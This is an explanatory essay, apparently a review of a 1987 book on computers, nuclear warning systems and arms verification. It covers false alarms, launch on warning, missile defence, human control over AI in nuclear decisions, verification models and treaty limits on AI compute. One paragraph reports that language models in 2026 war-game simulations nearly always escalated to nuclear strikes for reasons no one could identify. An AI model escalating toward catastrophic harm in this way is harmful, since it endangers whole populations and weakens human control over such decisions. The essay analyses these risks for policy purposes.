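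At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers called NORAD, the command in Colorado that ran the warning system, which had no sign of a launch. The screens cleared and then showed land-based missiles as well. About 100 bomber crews received orders to start their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. After three minutes and 12 seconds the duty officers cancelled the alert. They had noticed that the numbers followed no logical pattern and that displays at different headquarters showed different attacks.

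NORAD left the equipment alone, hoping the fault would recur, and it did three days later. A single chip had failed in a computer that passed warnings to the other headquarters. This computer constantly tested the line by sending dummy messages in the format of a real warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. The faulty chip replaced the zero with random digits.

The messages had no standard error check, although a crude one would probably have been enough. For example, the sender could add up the digits in each message and attach the total. The digits 0, 0, 0 would go out with a total of 0. If they arrived as 0, 2, 0, the total would not match and the receiver would reject the message.

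Human error caused the false alarm of 9 November 1979. Someone fed a tape of a simulated attack into a NORAD computer that was mistakenly connected to the live warning system. Ten fighter aircraft took off during the six-minute alert.

Borning did not think either incident had come close to starting a war, because people had time to see that something was wrong and NORAD's procedures called for a separate system to confirm any attack. This rule protects well against random errors. If satellites and radars each produce one ten-minute false alarm a year at random, the two will overlap about once in 26,000 years. But a realistic training tape supplies matching data for both, so their agreement is not evidence of an attack.

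Computers can also give wrong results when every part works. On 5 October 1960, the warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, because a radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon. Nobody had thought of the moon when deciding how the system should behave. Parnas feared this kind of error most, and extra hardware would not have prevented it.

Borning could not find out whether Soviet computers had made similar mistakes, but in September 1983 a Soviet satellite system had falsely reported American missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s.

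### Launch on warning

These errors are most dangerous under launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. The policy is attractive because incoming warheads would hit empty silos, but it leaves little time. A Soviet land-based missile took about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and American radars could detect it after about 15. Waiting for the radars to confirm the satellites' report therefore left at most 15 minutes to decide, send the order and launch. Missiles from submarines near the coast would arrive sooner, leaving even less time.

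The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a limited version, for use if American submarines ever became vulnerable. The United States would launch about 50 missiles unarmed and arm them in flight by coded command. He calculated that random electrical noise would almost never imitate the code. Borning accepted the calculation but thought it misleading, because it left out everything else that could go wrong. Garwin's plan relied on satellites alone and gave up the independent check by radar. The Soviet Union would also see 50 missiles coming, with no way to know they were unarmed.

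Neither superpower had formally adopted launch on warning, though both seem to have kept it as an option. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, testified that American forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning". The option would probably come into use only in a crisis, which Borning thought made it more dangerous, because officers are then least likely to dismiss a warning as a computer error.

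He gave an example from the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez and Hungarian crises. American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet on the move. Together the reports looked like the start of a war, although each was easy to explain alone. The jets were swans, the fighters were an escort for Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

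### Golden Dome

President Trump has revived Reagan's ambition. His executive order of 27 January 2025 called for a shield against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, including space-based interceptors that could hit missiles soon after launch. In May 2025 he estimated that the project, by then called "Golden Dome", would cost about $175 billion, and promised that it would be working before his term ended.

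Some of the old obstacles have shrunk. Computers are much faster, and the Eastport panel's preference for many small satellites looks much more practical now that SpaceX alone operates thousands of them. The panel had wondered whether 40,000 small platforms might be better than 400 large ones. But interceptors in orbit are always moving around the Earth, so most will be too far away to hit a missile as it rises. Hypersonic weapons also manoeuvre, which makes their paths harder to predict than those of the warheads Parnas worried about.

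*The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, also points out that the software for existing missile defences has to combine data from several regions, and that some of the equipment belongs to other countries. Engineers have made progress in that they can test individual interceptors against real targets, but they still can't rehearse a mass attack by an enemy who is trying to deceive them. That limitation is as strong an objection to Golden Dome as it was to SDI, although the software's size is now a weaker one.

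### AI and the decision to launch

The Texas National Security Review published *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* in June 2025 (Lin, 2025). Its author is almost certainly the Herbert Lin of Din's book. He has a doctorate in physics from MIT, where the 1985 paper appeared, and worked on defence policy and arms control for the House Armed Services Committee.

Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. He is interested in less dramatic uses, such as predicting when missile parts will fail, planning cruise missile routes, combining sensor data and suggesting options to commanders. The public doesn't know which of these any country has adopted.

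Four nuclear powers have made commitments about human control. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain promised that year to maintain "human political control", and France endorsed wording similar to that of the United States. In November 2024 China reported that Xi Jinping and President Biden had agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lin's list includes no Russian statement.

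Lin considers these promises useful but too weak. They would be kept even if a president made the decision knowing only what computers reported and recommended, but that president would have no more information than the admiral in DARPA's naval plan. People also tend to defer to computers. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which at least raise the question of what the human is supposed to do.

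Lin writes that an AI program combining all the sensor data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the attack simulated on the 1979 training tape for a real one, because a good training tape contains exactly the data that a real attack would produce. Recognising the false alarm required a person who could consider more than the sensor data.

He doubts that treaties will help much. Satellites can count missile silos but can't detect which program a computer is running, and even an on-site inspector could be fooled. He puts more faith in each country's restraint with its own systems.

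Lin gives governments six signs that a use of AI carries less risk: mistakes do little harm, civilian industry is doing something similar, people have time to review the output, someone can check it against the truth, the rest of the system works without it, and a safeguard exists for the worst failure. SDI's battle management would have failed at least three of these tests, because mistakes could have done great harm, people would have had too little time to review the output, and no one could have properly checked it before a war.

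Lin's standards have thus changed little in forty years. In a 1985 article for *Technology Review*, which Adams quotes, he suggested that the public should have "very little" confidence in missile defence software that no one could fully understand or test in operation. He now regards machine learning as another way of programming computers, one whose inner workings people generally cannot follow at all. But he is considering a wider range of uses. SDI was a single enormous system that the United States had to build or abandon, whereas AI can be used in almost any part of a nuclear force, and Lin is willing to accept it in many of them. He even suggests using it to strengthen human control, for example by flagging personnel whose conduct raises doubts about whether they should have access to nuclear weapons.

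## Artificial intelligence in arms control and verification

Four of the twelve chapters in Din's book treat computers as tools of arms control, and a fifth, by three Soviet authors, is about AI and disarmament. The subject became more pressing in December 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles and let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases.

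### Satellites and seismometers

Torleiv Orhaug's chapter is about the use of computers in monitoring and verification, which means checking whether the parties to a treaty comply with it. Two of the main sources of evidence in 1987 were satellites that photographed missile bases and seismometers that recorded underground nuclear tests.

A satellite check can start with two pictures of the same site from different days. The computer aligns them, evens out the brightness, subtracts one from the other pixel by pixel and marks the places where the difference exceeds a threshold. An analyst then looks at those places. In a picture of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels, or 100 million in all, if snow, shadows and poor alignment push one pixel in a thousand over the threshold, the computer marks 100,000 pixels as false alarms. A higher threshold removes many of these but also misses some real changes, and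 the method cannot detect a missile under a roof at any threshold.

Seismic verification starts with measurements of ground motion at several stations. Compression waves travel through rock at roughly 8 km a second and shear waves at about 4.5, so the delay between them gives the distance to the source. A delay of 100 seconds means about 1,000 km, and the distances from three stations fix the location. The computer must then classify the source as an explosion or an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions and makes strong compression waves, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault and makes relatively more shear and surface waves. A source 50 km down is also too deep to be a bomb. Small explosions are the hardest to tell from earthquakes, and a country can muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavity.

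Some programs of the 1980s also helped plan the monitoring itself. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, mentions one called the Regional Seismic Verification System. Its users could change assumptions about the instruments and about how much the other country wanted to cheat, then compare the results.

AI still does much the same sorting work, but does it better. The organisation in Vienna that monitors nuclear tests has a program, NET-VISA, that searches for the set of events that best explains both the signals detected and the lack of a signal at stations where a real event should have produced one. It proposes events that older software missed, and human analysts accept or reject them. The United Nations University's *The Promise and Perils of Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Stability* also predicts that machine learning will give arms controllers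 new ways to monitor nuclear weapons.

There are now fewer arms control treaties to monitor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and the two countries had not inspected each other's bases under it since 2020. A program that counts Russian missile silos today therefore gathers intelligence, but there is no treaty limit to check its count against.

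### Ivan and Sam

Paul Davis's chapter is about simulating nuclear strategy with "knowledge-based" programs, which he was developing at RAND. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) describes the work as it stood a year before the book. Davis and his colleagues wanted programs that could stand in for the superpowers' leaders. Because nobody knew how those leaders would behave in a war, the team planned several versions of each, and called the Soviet ones "Ivans" and the American ones "Sams".

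To create an Ivan, an analyst first wrote a short essay on Ivan's view of the world, strategy and temperament. The analyst then filled in a checklist of traits, such as Ivan's willingness to use nuclear weapons, and sketched what he would be thinking at a few critical moments. The analyst wrote the if-then rules last. One rule made this Ivan treat a NATO mobilisation as warning of a conventional war in Europe.

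In a simulated crisis, the program worked through a fixed series of steps:

1. Assess the current situation.
2. Adjust the assumptions about the opponent, other countries and how combat works.
3. Project how the situation will develop.
4. Decide how far to escalate, and set objectives.
5. Choose a war plan and fill in its details.
6. Simulate what would follow, then carry out the plan or go back and reconsider.

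The output was a decision with an explanation of how the program had reached it. Analysts who knew only a little programming could read and change the rules.

This might help arms control by letting analysts test a treaty in simulation. For example, suppose two versions of Ivan face the same NATO mobilisation. One follows a rule that frightened countries mobilise to defend themselves, so it waits, while the other follows a rule that mobilisation comes just before an attack, so it strikes the ports before reinforcements arrive. The analyst can add a treaty that requires NATO to announce its exercises a month ahead and see whether the second version still attacks.

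The weak point was the source of the rules because, as Davis and colleagues admitted, there were no real experts on superpower war to supply them. They tried out the issues on small groups that included veterans of war games and policymaking. In a judgement they called "inherently and unabashedly subjective", they concluded that the prototypes captured most of what these people thought important.

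Davis later gave the method a more modest purpose. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989), he wrote that such models "cannot be empirically validated" and are useful mainly for making a line of reasoning explicit. He thought that a leader who ordered a nuclear first strike would probably act from desperation and fatalism more than from calculation. He considered three beliefs especially dangerous: that total war is inevitable and about to begin, that the enemy will almost certainly strike first, and that striking second would be much worse than striking first.

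Planners who know these beliefs in advance can prepare answers to them. Davis's answer to the third was that a country could not save itself even by striking first, so it had already lost what it most hoped to gain. This use of the models is more convincing than using them for prediction, because the list of dangerous beliefs can help even if no real leader reasons quite like an Ivan.

He also warned that some policies made these beliefs more plausible. Plans to destroy the enemy's leadership and missiles quickly would work better in a first strike than in a second, giving both sides a reason to hurry. He wanted the superpowers to review such plans, separately and together, and to make their forces and communications harder to destroy.

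Language models now take the roles of Ivan and Sam in war games. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three of them against each other in simulated nuclear crises, and nearly every scenario led to nuclear escalation, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a crisis between two nuclear powers with a border dispute and answered their title's question with "We Don't Know". Ivan's decisions came from rules, so an analyst could have printed the one that led to a strike.

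That is a loss for Davis's purpose. In *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, Davis and Bracken (2022) still wanted AI to help players understand how an adversary might see a crisis, including what the adversary might get wrong. A language model can generate a far more fluent argument for an adversary's position than an Ivan could, but it is hard to learn much from its escalation if nobody can say what caused it.

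### When cheating pays

Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour contributed the book's chapter on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. The use of game theory in arms verification grew out of talks on a nuclear test ban, which stalled in the early 1960s because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. O'Neill (1990) recounts in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* that mathematicians began to study how to use such a small quota, since every visit to a suspicious site leaves fewer visits to deter later cheating.

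A simple example (an illustration, not Brams and Kilgour's model) shows the basic idea. Suppose a country gains g if it cheats without being caught and loses c if it is caught, compared with keeping the treaty. The chance of detection is p. On average, cheating brings

(1 − p) × g − p × c.

This is negative, so a state can expect to lose by cheating, when p is greater than g/(g + c). With g = 2 and c = 6, p must exceed 2/8, or 0.25. Monitoring that misses most violations can therefore deter them if the penalty is heavy enough. If c falls to 2 because other governments would only complain, p must exceed 0.5.

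The example treats the chance of detection as fixed, but inspectors choose how often to inspect, and inspections cost money. *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* (Kilgour and Brams, 1992) models this choice. If both sides choose at the same time, the inspected country is never certain to comply. If it were, the inspector would save money by not inspecting, and the country would then have a reason to cheat.

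The inspector can avoid this problem by announcing an inspection plan in advance and credibly committing to it. Suppose, in the example above, that each inspection has a 50 per cent chance of finding a violation. A country that knows it faces an inspection more than half the time has no reason to cheat. The method fails if inspections are too weak, since with a 20 per cent chance of finding a violation, even constant inspection gives p = 0.2, below the required 0.25.

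The example also ignores false accusations. O'Neill puts the chapter in Din's book among models in which the evidence is a single indicator that reads either "innocent" or "guilty". Such an indicator can miss a violation or falsely signal one. In 1979 Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, told the Senate that verification with a 90 to 100 per cent chance of detecting violations counted as "high confidence". O'Neill pointed out that a government could reach 100 per cent by always accusing the other side, but the treaty would then collapse.

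Reagan's officials instead wanted evidence that was as unambiguous as possible, and O'Neill built a model to show why this was a mistake. In the model, the inspected country's temptation to cheat varies, and the country knows how good the monitoring is. One of his worked examples compares two monitoring systems.

| | Old system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "guilty" reading if the country cheats | 30% | 76% |
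| Chance of a "guilty" reading if it complies | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that it cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance that it has cheated, given a "guilty" reading | 63% | 50% |

The better system is more accurate in both directions, but its "guilty" readings are wrong as often as they are right. In 1,000 such cases, the country would cheat in about 116, and 88 of these would give a "guilty" reading. The 884 honest cases would also give 88, because the system deters most cheating and honest cases therefore far outnumber violations. An official who judged the two systems by how sure a "guilty" reading made him of a violation would choose the wrong one.

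Better sensors can also raise new doubts by revealing smaller discrepancies. After the INF Treaty, for example, American officials worried that the Soviet list of missiles did not match the CIA's production records.

Real governments may not fit the example. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) divides treaty partners into those who will cheat anyway, those who will comply anyway and those whom monitoring can deter. The formula applies only to the last group, and Weissenberger found that in some cases it is best not to verify at all. A country can also choose how much to cheat. *Optimal cheating and inspection strategies under a chemical weapons treaty* (Kilgour, 1990) presents a model that assumes more cheating brings a larger gain but is easier to detect.

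Choosing values for g and c is more awkward. Beaumont, Evans and colleagues complain in *Confidence analysis for nuclear arms control* that it is hard to justify the values that normal game theory assigns to events. This matters less for the simple formula, which depends only on the ratio of penalty to gain. If the penalty is between one and nine times the gain, the required chance of detection is between 50 and 10 per cent. That range is wide, but it is enough to rule out a demand for near-certainty. In *National security games*, Brams and Kilgour (1988) themselves discussed a deeper assumption, that each country acts as a single rational player. The leaders in Davis's work on first strikes, who act from desperation, would not fit that assumption.

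### ARMCO-1

The last chapter, "ARMCO-1: An expert system for nuclear arm control", is about Din's own program. The only mention of the program outside the book seems to be this title in SIPRI's contents list. If it resembled other expert systems of the time, it could list the rules behind each answer.

Expert systems are better suited to arms control than to war because negotiators write down many of the rules. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never formally entered into force, limited each superpower to 1,200 launchers for ballistic missiles with several independently aimed warheads. It also had a counting rule that would fit an expert system well: IF a country has tested a type of missile with several such warheads, THEN count every missile of that type as having them.

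In a hypothetical case not taken from ARMCO-1, a country has 300 launchers for one type of multiple-warhead missile but says that 200 of them hold a single-warhead version. It has another 950 launchers for other multiple-warhead missiles, so by its own count it has 1,050, which is under the limit of 1,200. The program applies the rule, counts all 300, and reports a total of 1,250, an excess of 50, along with the rule responsible. A negotiator could also use the program to find out how a change in the wording would affect each side.

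The program can easily do the arithmetic, but it relies on a person to have correctly identified the missile in the photograph as this type, and it has no written rule for deciding whether an excess of 50 justifies ending a treaty.

### Limiting AI by treaty

Gennady Kochetkov, Vladimir Averchev and Viktor Sergeev called their chapter "Artificial intelligence and disarmament". The title does not show whether they regarded AI as a help or an obstacle, but the Soviet setting gives some reason to think they saw it as a help. Kirtchik, in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, describes the Soviet Academy of Sciences' AI research of the 1970s and 1980s as part of a larger movement to make Soviet government more rational. Advice on disarmament would have been a natural extension of that work, although they may have thought otherwise.

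A treaty could also limit AI itself, most simply by restricting its uses. Countries are seeking such restrictions in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and some have also promised to keep nuclear launches under human control. In *Artificial Intelligence, Non-proliferation and Disarmament*, a SIPRI compendium by Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, Alice Saltini calls for international dialogue and regulation to prevent AI in nuclear command systems from causing catastrophic escalation.

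Limits on use are hard to check, as Lin argued about nuclear forces. A drone that picks its own targets can have the same wings, camera and warhead as one that waits for a human order, and its owner can change the software the day after an inspection. Under the simple formula, if inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of discovering the forbidden software, the penalty for being caught has to be more than 19 times the gain from cheating to deter it. It is hard to imagine governments imposing a penalty that large on a major power.

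Opponents of a treaty can exaggerate such problems. In his 1985 SIPRI book on verification, Allan Krass reported a suspicion that calling one ban unverifiable was "really a cover for opposition". But he also thought that most arms control proposals raised genuine doubts about verification, and a ban on software that nobody can see surely raises them too.

Computing hardware is easier to count. Suppose a treaty bans training an AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. Training a model at the limit would take about 29,000 chips 100 days. The chips would need a large building and tens of megawatts of electricity. Only a few companies can make such chips, so inspectors could start with the factories' sales and look for missing chips.

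A chip in a legal data centre can also do forbidden work, so inspectors would need records of what the chips had computed. Those records could expose commercial and military secrets. The cap would also miss copies of a finished model, since running one takes far fewer chips than training it. As researchers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, a fixed limit would allow increasingly dangerous models.

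An article in War on the Rocks argues that fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Closer inspection reveals more secrets. If the inspected country hides some of the data to protect its secrets, doubts remain, and domestic opponents of the treaty can use those doubts to demand still closer inspection. AI makes this harder because software that is better at finding violations in the inspectors' data is also better at inferring things the inspectors were not supposed to learn.

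The same article discusses a more modest bargain, in which countries would warn each other about advances in AI without agreeing to limit what they build. The warnings would make surprises less damaging. Such a bargain is most plausible when neither side can be certain that a lead will last.
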